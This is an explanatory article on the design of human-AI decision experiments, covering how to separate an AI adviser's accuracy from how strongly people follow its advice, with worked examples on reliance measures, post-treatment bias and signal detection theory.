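# Separating how able an AI adviser is from how strongly people follow it: the design of human-AI decision experiments

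## How an experiment on AI advice works, and what it can vary

In human-AI decision experiments, people receive advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system and make the final decision themselves. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and medical researchers run these experiments to find out whether the advice improves decisions. That depends on how good the advice is and how far people act on it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 400 South Korean employees AI advice on a hypothetical pension portfolio. They point out that advice, whether accurate or not, affects outcomes only to the extent that people act on it.

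The basic experiment needs a case with a known right answer, the person's own answer, the AI's advice and a final decision. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, built a simple version around factory quality control. Eighty students looked at pictures of vertical bars and decided from their length whether a product was intact or faulty. The bars for faulty and intact products differed in average length, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could get every case right. The students first worked alone, then with a decision aid that showed a red "Sort out" cue or a green "Pass" cue, but they still made the decision themselves. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Wiczorek and Meyer adjusted the pictures so that an unaided person would be right about 80% of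 the time, between the two aids.

The researchers knew which products were faulty, so they could score the students alone, the aid alone, and the students working with the aid. Some tasks cannot be scored this way. A pension portfolio has no single right answer, so Choi and colleagues could measure how far people moved towards the advice but not whether each move was right.

*Capability* is how good the AI's advice is on the task before any person acts on it, which is 90% or 70% in the factory task. *Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the advice. An *override* is a final decision that goes against the advice. The *following rate* is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the advice, including cases where the person would have agreed anyway. *Compliance strength* is how strongly people follow the advice, measured where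 possible on cases in which the AI's answer and the person's own answer differ. This last term is not settled in the research literature, and it does not refer to whether an AI system obeys its own instructions.

### Recording a first answer

To know whether the person and the AI differed, researchers need the person's own answer. They usually get it with the judge-advisor format, which researchers commonly trace to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The "judge" answers, sees the advice, and then answers again. In one trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read the AI's prediction with an explanation, picked out the features the AI had highlighted (a check that they had read it), and gave a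 final prediction and a new confidence rating.

In the one-step format, the person sees the case and the advice together and answers once. This format is less common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty asked people for a first answer before showing them the advice, and four used the one-step format. Some used both.

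The choice of format can change how people respond to the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared one-step and two-step formats with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read 40 X-ray images of dogs and looked for 33 possible findings in each. An AI tool flagged the findings it rated as likely. In the one-step group, 11 radiologists saw the flags together with the image. In the two-step group, the other eight entered a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the one-step group reported it 71% of the time and the two-step group 65%. The one-step group was also more likely than the two-step group to agree with the AI when it was wrong.

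Perhaps people are reluctant to revise a judgement once they have committed to it. The groups were small, and Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on the same comparison that detected no difference. Still, the result suggests that the judge-advisor format, although it measures influence cleanly, may underestimate how much the same advice would influence people in a clinic where they see it immediately.

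Researchers who keep the one-step format can use other data to estimate how people would have answered without advice. Wiczorek and Meyer used the block of cases that each student had done alone, and a separate group without advice would serve the same purpose. Fogliato and colleagues also used the AI's cutoff for flagging a finding, which was 60% confidence, and compared findings on either side of it. At the cutoff, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the one-step format and by 11 in the two-step format. All these methods estimate the average influence of advice, but they can't show what a particular radiologist would have answered on a particular image without it.

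### Measuring how strongly people follow

For choices between fixed answers, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a *reliance level*:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The measure is how often the person ends up with the AI's answer, counting only the cases in which the two initially differ. Guo and colleagues leave out the other cases because the measure has no meaning there. If someone has already decided "faulty" and the aid then agrees by showing "Sort out", the final decision looks the same whether the person relies on the cue or ignores it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes those cases for the same reason.

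Suppose a person judges 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI. Alone, the person would get 70 right and the AI would get 80 right. The person keeps any answer that matches the AI's, and switches to the AI's answer in 40% of the cases where the two differ.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Final decision matches the AI | Final decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
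| AI right, person wrong | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| AI wrong, person right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 82 | 74 |

The following rate is 82%, but the person switched to the AI's answer in only 12 of 30 disagreements, a compliance strength of 40%, and overrode the AI in the other 18. The following rate would have been 70% even if the person had never looked at the advice. Someone who purely guessed would initially agree with the AI on about 50 cases, and switching on 40% of the other 50 would add 20 more, so their following rate would also be 70%. The same rate can therefore come from someone who ignores the AI and from someone who switches to its answer in 40% of disagreements.

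The radiologists show the same gap in real data. Final diagnoses in the two-step group matched the AI on 89% of findings, but about 88% had already matched before the radiologists saw its output. After seeing it, they changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those on which they had first disagreed with the AI. Much of the agreement was easy to reach because most of the 33 findings are absent from most dogs, and the AI flagged only 11% of findings.

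Counting only disagreements discards data. One analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses only the 206 trials, from 27 participants, in which the first answer differed from the AI's. It found that people who were more confident in their first answer adopted the AI's less often. Compliance strength therefore varies with how sure people feel about the cases in front of them, so two groups are comparable only if they work on similar cases. Compliance strength also doesn't show whether people followed the AI in the right cases. Guo and colleagues distinguish the loss from following too much or too little from the loss from following in the wrong cases.

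Numerical answers need another measure, because people can settle somewhere between their own figure and the AI's. The standard one is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If someone estimates the distance between two cities at 300 km, sees advice of 400 km, and settles on 340 km, the weight is (340 − 300) / (400 − 300) = 0.4, so the person moved 40% of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it in full, and a negative value means they moved away from it. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and if the two are close, a small revision produces a very large weight. Researchers therefore cap the value, usually at 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, capped it at 5. Their participants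 answered on a sliding scale of confidence, and the higher cap kept the cases in which people ended up more confident than the advice.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from judge-advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants, and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. They found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality would give the advice a weight of 0.5. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own estimate *egocentric discounting*.

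Very different behaviour can produce the same average. An average of 40% may mean that everyone moved 40% of the way to the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it outright while the rest ignored it. In the pension experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolio, and those who did made about half of the suggested adjustment. The average could rise by the same amount if more people revised or if those who revised went further.

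### The words compliance and reliance

Research on AI advice took the word "compliance" from research on alarms, where it has a narrower meaning. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews that usage. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance is doing nothing when it is silent, because silence is taken as a sign that all is well. The distinction is useful because frequent false alarms reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer measured both against the students' unaided work. Compliance was how much less evidence a student needed to call a product faulty when the cue was red, and reliance was how much more the student needed when it was green.

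Most studies of AI advice drop the distinction and use "reliance" for following the advice whatever its content. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), though, uses "compliance" for heeding an AI helper, and *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes the typical experiment as one in which the user accepts or overrides a prediction. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has yet to settle on its measures. Eight of their 22 studies report an "agreement fraction", which is another name for the following rate. Eight report a "switch fraction", which by their formula is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. In the 100-case example above, these would be 82% and 40%, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which cases each one counted.

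All of these measures describe behaviour, which does not always match trust, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace observing what people decide. Drnec and colleagues cite people who reported high trust in a machine but chose to work by hand, and others who reported little trust but relied on a poor machine when they were busy.

### What researchers can change

An experimenter can change the advice itself, as Wiczorek and Meyer did with their two aids. Choi and colleagues randomly recommended either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio to each person, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to the final portfolios. An experimenter can also keep the advice the same and change what accompanies it. Choi and colleagues added a short written rationale for some participants, which did not detectably change how much of the advice they took. Vodrahalli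 and colleagues gave two groups identical advice and told one that it came from an AI and the other that it came from people.

People follow advice more closely when they believe the adviser is good. In the datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled for their meta-analysis, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. They conclude that only perceived quality, and not the advice's actual accuracy, independently predicted how much weight people gave it. The claim about accuracy is weakly supported, because they could code accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of the joint analysis.

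Wiczorek and Meyer varied feedback as well as the aid. Half of the students in each group learned after every decision whether they had been right. With the 90% aid, students who got feedback used the aid more and judged the products better. Students followed the 70% aid even though they would have done better relying on their own judgment, and feedback did not correct this.

A factory manager whose inspectors are right about 80% of the time on their own would have to decide whether to get a better model and whether to encourage the inspectors to follow the present one more. Replacing the 70%-accurate aid with the 90%-accurate one helps only to the extent that the inspectors act on the new advice. If they followed the 70%-accurate aid more often without getting better at judging when it is right, their decisions would get worse. Following the 90%-accurate aid more often in the same way would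 improve their decisions.

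## Why changing capability and compliance together spoils the inference

Suppose the factory manager replaces the old aid with a new one and the inspectors make better decisions. The new aid may give better advice, but the inspectors may also follow it more often. If both changed, the manager can't tell from the improvement alone how much came from each. How often the inspectors follow the aid is then a *confound*, a second factor that changes along with the one under study, so researchers can't separate the two effects.

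### Why two systems usually differ in both

Team accuracy depends on both the AI's capability and how people follow its advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme cases. If an AI is always right, every override is a mistake, but if it is often wrong, people can still make perfect final decisions by overriding every error and nothing else. Team accuracy therefore doesn't show how often people follow the AI. For example, if an AI is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a group that overrides it 5 times, always correctly, gets 75 cases right. A group that overrides it 45 times, correctly in 25 cases and wrongly in 20, also gets 75 right.

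People tend to follow an AI more when they think it is better, as Bailey and colleagues found for advisers in general. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people quickly came to over-rely on good automation and under-relied on poor automation. But the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study followed even the 70% aid too much.

Finally, a more convincing AI often gives different answers from a less convincing one. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, show one reason with a mathematical model in which people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases where they are confident. The AI is therefore followed more often if it matches people's confident answers, including the wrong ones, but its advice is useful only if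 it is accurate on the cases where they are unsure. Amin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single AI generally cannot do both as well as two specialised ones. They took the link between agreement and trust from earlier experiments, and tested their designs on simulated decision-makers, partly built from real data on people's accuracy and confidence.

A new system will therefore usually differ from the old one both in what it advises and in how readily people accept it. Randomly assigning people to the two systems does not solve this, because it makes the two groups alike but the systems still differ in both ways.

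### A worked example

In the simplest model, a person uses the AI's answer with probability *c* and their own answer otherwise, and this choice is unrelated to whether the advice is right. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the unaided person with probability *h*, then:

team accuracy = c·a + (1 − c)·h

When the two answers are the same, it doesn't matter which one the person uses, so *c* is the compliance strength. The formula matches the 100-case example in the previous section, where *a* = 0.80, *h* = 0.70 and *c* = 0.40 give a team accuracy of 0.32 + 0.42 = 0.74.

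Now suppose that people working alone are right 60% of the time. The old AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it with probability 0.50, so team accuracy is 0.35 + 0.30 = 65%. The new AI is right 80% of the time and people follow it with probability 0.70, so team accuracy is 0.56 + 0.18 = 74%. An experiment that compares the two systems finds a gain of 9 percentage points. It includes only two of the four possible combinations:

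| | Followed with probability 0.50 | Followed with probability 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 70% of the time | 65% (old system) | 67% |
| AI right 80% of the time | 70% | 74% (new system) |

The other two cells let us split the 9-point gain. Better advice at the old level of following adds 5 points, from 65% to 70%. Stronger following of the old advice adds 2 points, from 65% to 67%. The remaining 2 points are an interaction effect, which appears only when both changes happen.

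The interaction arises because better advice helps only when people follow it. Raising the AI's accuracy by 10 points adds 5 points to the team's accuracy if people follow the advice half the time, and 7 points if they follow it 70% of the time. Likewise, raising the follow rate from 50% to 70% adds 2 points with the old AI and 4 with the new one. We could therefore attribute either 5 or 7 of the 9 points gained to capability, depending on which change we count first.

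Here the formula supplied the two missing cells. It assumes that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, which may not be true, so researchers would have to run those two conditions in a real experiment.

Stronger following can also lower team accuracy. If the AI is right only 50% of the time and the person 60%, team accuracy falls from 55% to 53% when the probability of following rises from 0.50 to 0.70. Raising *c* changes team accuracy by the increase in *c* times (*a* − *h*), so the effect depends on whether the AI is better or worse than the person. If both are right 60% of the time, following has no effect, and a researcher who tested only that AI might wrongly conclude that following never matters.

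The two changes can also cancel out. If people followed the 80%-accurate AI with probability 0.25, perhaps because it often contradicted them, team accuracy would be 0.20 + 0.45 = 65%, the same as with the old system. The experiment would find no difference in team accuracy, even though the AIs' own accuracy differs by 10 points.

The formula gives a weighted average, so the team accuracy it predicts can never exceed that of the better of the person and the AI. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive the equal-weight case, in which someone who picks at random whenever the two answers differ gets the average of the two accuracies, however often the person and the AI make the same mistakes.

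### Why adjusting for following does not help

A researcher who has compared only the old and new systems cannot isolate the effect of capability afterwards by using a regression to control for how often people followed each system. How often people follow the advice is itself a result of which system they received. If people follow the new AI more because they can see that it is better, controlling for following removes part of the effect of its capability.

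Following also shares causes with accuracy. People may follow more on hard cases, where they and the AI both make more mistakes, and less skilled people may follow more than experts. Suppose one AI gives identical answers to multiple-choice questions in two versions, one worded plainly and the other more assertively. Half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The AI gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, and people alone get 80% and 40%. The assertive wording makes people follow more on easy questions only:

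| | Plain wording | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's answer on easy questions | 20% | 60% |
| Used the AI's answer on hard questions | 80% | 80% |
| Right, all decisions | 65% | 67% |
| Right, when the person used the AI's answer | 58% | 67% |
| Right, when the person kept their own answer | 72% | 67% |

The assertive wording raises team accuracy by 2 points, entirely because people follow the AI more, since the AI's answers and therefore its capability are the same in both versions. But among decisions in which people used the AI's answer, the assertive version looks 9 points better, because more of those decisions concern easy questions. Among decisions in which people kept their own answer, it looks 5 points worse. A regression that adjusts for following averages these two comparisons and gives an estimated advantage of about 3.5 points for the assertive version. The researcher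 would mistake that for a difference in capability.

Statisticians call this *post-treatment bias*. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that experimenters often distort their results by adjusting for something the treatment could have affected. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers emailed American election officials under white or Latino names. The researchers randomised the names, so they could soundly compare reply rates, which were 70.5% for white names and 64.8% for Latino names. They then compared how friendly the replies were. This comparison is flawed because the name affected who replied, so the officials who answered Latino names may differ from those who answered white names. Comparing accuracy only among people who followed the AI has the same flaw.

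In the wording example, adjusting for difficulty as well would remove the bias. In practice, the researcher would have to measure everything that affects both following and accuracy, including skill, attention and how misleading each case is. Evidence for Action's *Methods Notes* (2021) explain that adjusting for a variable affected by both the treatment and unmeasured factors can create an association where there is no causal effect. Researchers randomise so that they don't have to measure every such factor.

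Adjusting for things measured before the treatment avoids this bias. A researcher could record each person's accuracy on practice cases, or their attitude to AI, before showing any advice. However, asking these questions first may change how people respond. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem. These measurements also don't show how often the same people would have followed the other system.

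### How a more capable AI could make a team less accurate

In the formula above, better advice never lowers team accuracy if *c* stays the same. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe how it could. In their model, a worker chooses between two answers using the worker's own evidence and the AI's. Some of the evidence is the same, and *overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. Each side's evidence adds up to a score, which is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. (The score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other.)

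A fully rational worker allows for the overlap when combining the scores. A worker who ignores it simply adds them:

total = worker's score + trust × AI's score

*Trust* is the weight the worker puts on the AI's score, where 1 means no discount. A worker who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's counts the shared evidence twice, which is called *correlation neglect*. If the same clue has misled both the worker and the AI, the AI's advice looks like independent confirmation and can outweigh other evidence for the correct answer.

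Kong and colleagues prove that a worker who ignores overlap can do worse with the AI than alone if overlap is greater than 1 − trust/2 and the AI is weak enough. In their formulas, a worker who is right 76% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully, and already has 90% of the AI's evidence is right 75.4% of the time when working with an AI that is right 59% of the time. With a better AI, right 65% of the time, the team's accuracy falls to 75.1%, because there is more shared evidence to count twice and little that is new. Once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, the team does better than the worker alone. The fall is very small at this level of trust, but it comes entirely from the change in capability, because the worker uses the same rule throughout.

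Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. ChatBench randomly gave each worker one of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both old by the standards of late 2026. Kong and colleagues used the part in which workers answered alone and stated their confidence before consulting the AI, which gave 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

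| | Right, AI alone | Right, worker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Across both models, AI help raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. GPT-4o alone was still more accurate than the workers it helped, while the difference for Llama could have been due to chance.

Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence 0.285 of the weight that a fully rational worker would have given it. This weight is different from the rate at which workers followed the AI. They followed GPT-4o in 70% of the cases where their first answer differed from its answer, because strong evidence can change a decision even when it is discounted. The estimate also depends on how the researchers measured the AI's evidence. They used the share of up to 50 attempts in which the AI got the question right. Workers never saw this share, so some of their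 apparent distrust may be reasonable uncertainty about the AI's accuracy.

The data give no sign that a more capable AI made workers less accurate. At a trust level of 0.285, the AI would do harm only if overlap exceeded 86%. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of overlap are 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and an alternative method gives 48% and 37%, still far below 86%. Kong and colleagues also reject the assumption that workers ignored the overlap completely.

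The same data can partly separate capability from behaviour. GPT-4o improved workers' accuracy by 8.1 points more than Llama did. To explain the gap, Kong and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the worker's first answer was right and whether the AI was right. For each group, they calculated how often the final answer was right, combining data from both models. They then estimated how large the gap would be if workers had behaved identically within each group and only the group sizes had differed between the models. Differences in group size accounted for about 93% of the gap (95% confidence interval 68% to 148%). They detected no difference in how workers responded to the two models within the groups.

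This is evidence against assuming that a better AI always changes how people respond to it. But the separation relies on comparing groups that depend partly on the AI's answers. GPT-4o and Llama got different questions wrong, and the ones GPT-4o got wrong may be harder for people to judge. Kong and colleagues also excluded 685 pairs in which the AI had not committed to one option. If the two models hedged on different kinds of questions, that exclusion could introduce post-treatment bias.

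### Why studies are hard to compare

Pooling experiments doesn't remove the problem if they also differ in both how able the AI is and how strongly people follow it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The results varied widely, and they attribute 97.7% of the variation in the second comparison to real differences between studies or conditions rather than sampling error.

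They tested whether features such as the type of task, the type of AI and the presence of an explanation could account for this variation. They coded 11 features, but not how often people followed the AI. In a separate comparison, teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people alone, and 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI. The shortfall could mean that people overrode a good AI too often, or that they overrode it in the wrong cases. The pooled results can't show which without data on when people followed the AI.

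One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows how little can be learned from an AI's accuracy alone. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Under the simple formula, the hotel result means that people followed the AI with probability 0.78. No value of *c* can produce the bird result, because 90% is higher than either people or the AI achieved alone, so people must have been choosing when to follow. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, following depends on people's skill as well as on the system.

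More recent studies show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI working alone. For the rest, a reader can't tell how capable the AI was on the task, and so can't separate its capability from how people used it. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that features of tasks, people and systems overlap across studies, so their regressions can't isolate the effect of each, and they call for controlled experiments.

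In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues also proposed common standards for such experiments, including shared benchmark tasks and separate scores for the person, the AI and the team. Those scores would let researchers compare capability across experiments. To compare how strongly people follow the AI, they would also need to report compliance strength.

### When the joint effect is enough

One objection is that real systems change capability and compliance at once. When a hospital replaces its diagnostic software, the advice changes, and how often doctors follow it may change too. If a randomised trial finds that diagnoses are 9 points more accurate with the new system, the hospital has good reason to adopt it, whatever caused the improvement. An experiment that forced doctors to follow both systems equally often might describe a situation that never occurs in practice.

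This objection is right about the decision to adopt. A fair comparison of two complete systems measures the joint effect of capability and compliance, and the hospital doesn't need to split it. The objection is stronger if doctors follow the new system more because they have seen that it is more accurate. The extra compliance is then a result of better capability, so it makes sense to count it as part of the benefit.

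But the hospital can't tell from the 9 points what to change next. In the worked example, keeping the old system and training doctors to follow it more would have gained 2 points, while better advice with no change in following would have gained 5. If the hospital knows only the total, it can't weigh the cost of training against the cost of new software. Nor can it tell whether doctors follow the new system because it is more accurate or because it sounds more certain. If they follow it because of its confident tone, the supplier could add the same tone to a system that is right only half the time, and diagnoses would get worse.

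The joint effect also holds only while people keep responding as they did in the trial. If a widely reported error made doctors go back to following the new system only half the time, its advantage over the old system's trial result would shrink from 9 points to 5, even though the software had not changed.

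## What counts as the same capability

An experimenter who wants to study following on its own has to hold the AI's capability fixed. The formula for team accuracy treats capability as one number, but two AIs that are right equally often can still lead people to different decisions. An experimenter might hold any of six things fixed, listed here roughly from the loosest standard to the strictest:

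| Held fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| The same model weights | Accuracy, because of the prompt, the reasoning effort and the test setup |
| The same average accuracy | Which types of case the AI is good at |
| The same accuracy within each type of case | The kind of mistake, such as false alarms or misses |
| The same pattern of errors | Which individual cases the AI gets wrong |
| The same answer on every case | Explanations, confidence scores, timing, and what people know about the AI |
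| The same total information | Incentives, time to decide, and permission to override |

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. An experimenter can easily keep them the same by using one model throughout, but that doesn't guarantee that any of the other standards is met.

### One model, several levels of accuracy

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of turn-based games without instructions, so an AI has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports scores from 17.5% to 99.9% for one OpenAI model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, so more effort did not always help. In another setup, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests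 and condensed long conversations, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort.

The same model can score very differently depending on the setup used to test it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when the official setup discarded its reasoning after each move and 38.3% when OpenAI's setup retained it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted that companies might use different general-purpose settings, as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost.

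In an experiment on advice, the setup includes the prompt. Suppose a researcher instructs a model to sound more confident for half of the participants. The instruction could also change some of the model's answers, so the two groups would receive advice of different quality from the same weights. A change of tone would probably matter much less than losing all record of earlier reasoning, but the researcher can't assume that it has no effect. The researcher can check by scoring the model's answers to the experiment's cases under both prompts. The same check applies to a model that developers have trained further to be more convincing, which may be as accurate as the original despite having different weights.

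### The same average accuracy

Suppose that two AIs are each right 80% of the time on a set of cases, half of them easy and half hard. AI A is much better on the easy cases, while AI B is equally good on both. Whichever AI they have, people use its answer on 20% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and otherwise keep their own:

| | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
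| Person alone | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| AI A alone | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| AI B alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Person with AI A | 91% | 62% | 76.5% |
| Person with AI B | 88% | 74% | 81% |

Team accuracy is 4.5 points higher with AI B, although the two AIs have the same average accuracy and people behave the same way with both. This is because AI B is more accurate on the hard cases, which is where people use the advice. A researcher who checked only the averages might wrongly conclude that people used AI B's advice more skilfully.

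To rule this out, the researcher can score each AI separately on easy and hard cases, or on each disease or product, and choose cases on which the scores match. But AIs with equal scores on every type of case can still make different mistakes. One may pass faulty products while another may reject good ones, and an inspector has reason to respond to them differently.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for an alarm

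Researchers describe such differences with *signal detection theory*. For example, an aid might give every product a score for how faulty it looks. Faulty products score higher on average, but some intact products score higher than some faulty ones. The aid sounds an alarm whenever the score is above a threshold. A *hit* is an alarm for a faulty product, a *false alarm* is an alarm for an intact one, and a *miss* is no alarm for a faulty one.

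*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. It describes how well the aid can tell faulty products from intact ones. The threshold determines how much evidence it takes to set off the alarm. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, then:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − t)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − t)

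Here *t* is how far the threshold is above the neutral point, which is halfway between the two averages, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

Take an aid with a d′ of 1.5. At the neutral threshold, *t* is 0, so the aid catches Φ(0.75) = 77% of faulty products and sounds a false alarm for Φ(−0.75) = 23% of intact ones. If the manufacturer lowers the threshold by 0.5, the aid catches 89% of faulty products, but false alarms rise to 40%. If 100 of every 1,000 products are faulty, the results are:

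| | Neutral threshold | Threshold 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm | 77 | 89 |
| Faulty, no alarm | 23 | 11 |
| Intact, alarm | 204 | 361 |
| Intact, no alarm | 696 | 539 |
| Aid is right | 77% | 63% |
| Alarms that are true | 27% | 20% |
| Silences that are right | 97% | 98% |

The aid's accuracy falls by almost 15 points, although it still tells faulty products from good ones equally well. Raising the threshold to 1.5 above neutral increases accuracy to 91%, but the aid then catches only 23% of faulty products. An aid that never sounded an alarm would be right 90% of the time. When faults are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how often the alarm sounds.

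The most accurate threshold is also not always the best one. Missing a naval mine is far worse than checking a harmless rock, so designers of mine detectors accept many false alarms. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) manipulated the importance of errors as well as their type and the model's accuracy.

These figures also depend on how common the faults are. If 1% of products were faulty, only 3% of the alarms at the neutral threshold would be true. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, points out that developers usually test cancer-detection software on sets of breast X-rays with many cancers, whereas fewer than 1% of real screening cases have one. In an earlier experiment that Kunar describes, people also missed more targets when targets were rarer: 7% when half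 of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. An experimenter who compares two AIs therefore needs to keep the share of cases that contain a target the same, even if the AIs' sensitivity is known.

An experimenter can change an aid's sensitivity without changing its balance of errors. In their factory experiment, Wiczorek and Meyer used two aids with d′ values of 2.6 and 1.05 and gave both a neutral threshold, so that each aid's red and green cues were equally reliable. Other alarm experiments changed the threshold instead.

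### Equally accurate aids that make different mistakes

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an early experiment on how people respond to better and worse warnings. Students did a task that resembled controlling a production process, using a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative ones throughout. Uninformative warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging. The results suggested that acting on alarms and relying on silence might be separate kinds of behaviour. Meyer (2004) later argued, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, that a rational person's response to an alarm depends only on how often alarms are true, and their response to silence only on how often silence is right.

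*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared aids that were equally accurate but made opposite mistakes. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, and these failures occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 48 trials (60%). One of these aids caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

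Dixon and colleagues report how often students agreed with each aid when it was right and when it was wrong. The last two rows of this table follow from those rates and the number of trials of each kind:

| | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone is right | 60% | 60% |
| Students agreed with true alarms | 93% | 100% |
| Students agreed with false alarms | 35% | No false alarms |
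| Students agreed with correct silences | 92% | 82% |
| Students agreed with misses | No misses | 5% |
| Final answer matches the aid | 70% | 53% |
| Final answer is right | 82% | 89% |

Both aids were 60% accurate, but students followed the aid with false alarms more often and made worse decisions with it. They accepted about a third of its false alarms, while students with the other aid watched the gauge themselves and caught nearly all the failures that aid missed. A researcher who knew only the aids' accuracy might overlook this difference and blame the worse decisions on how often students followed the aid.

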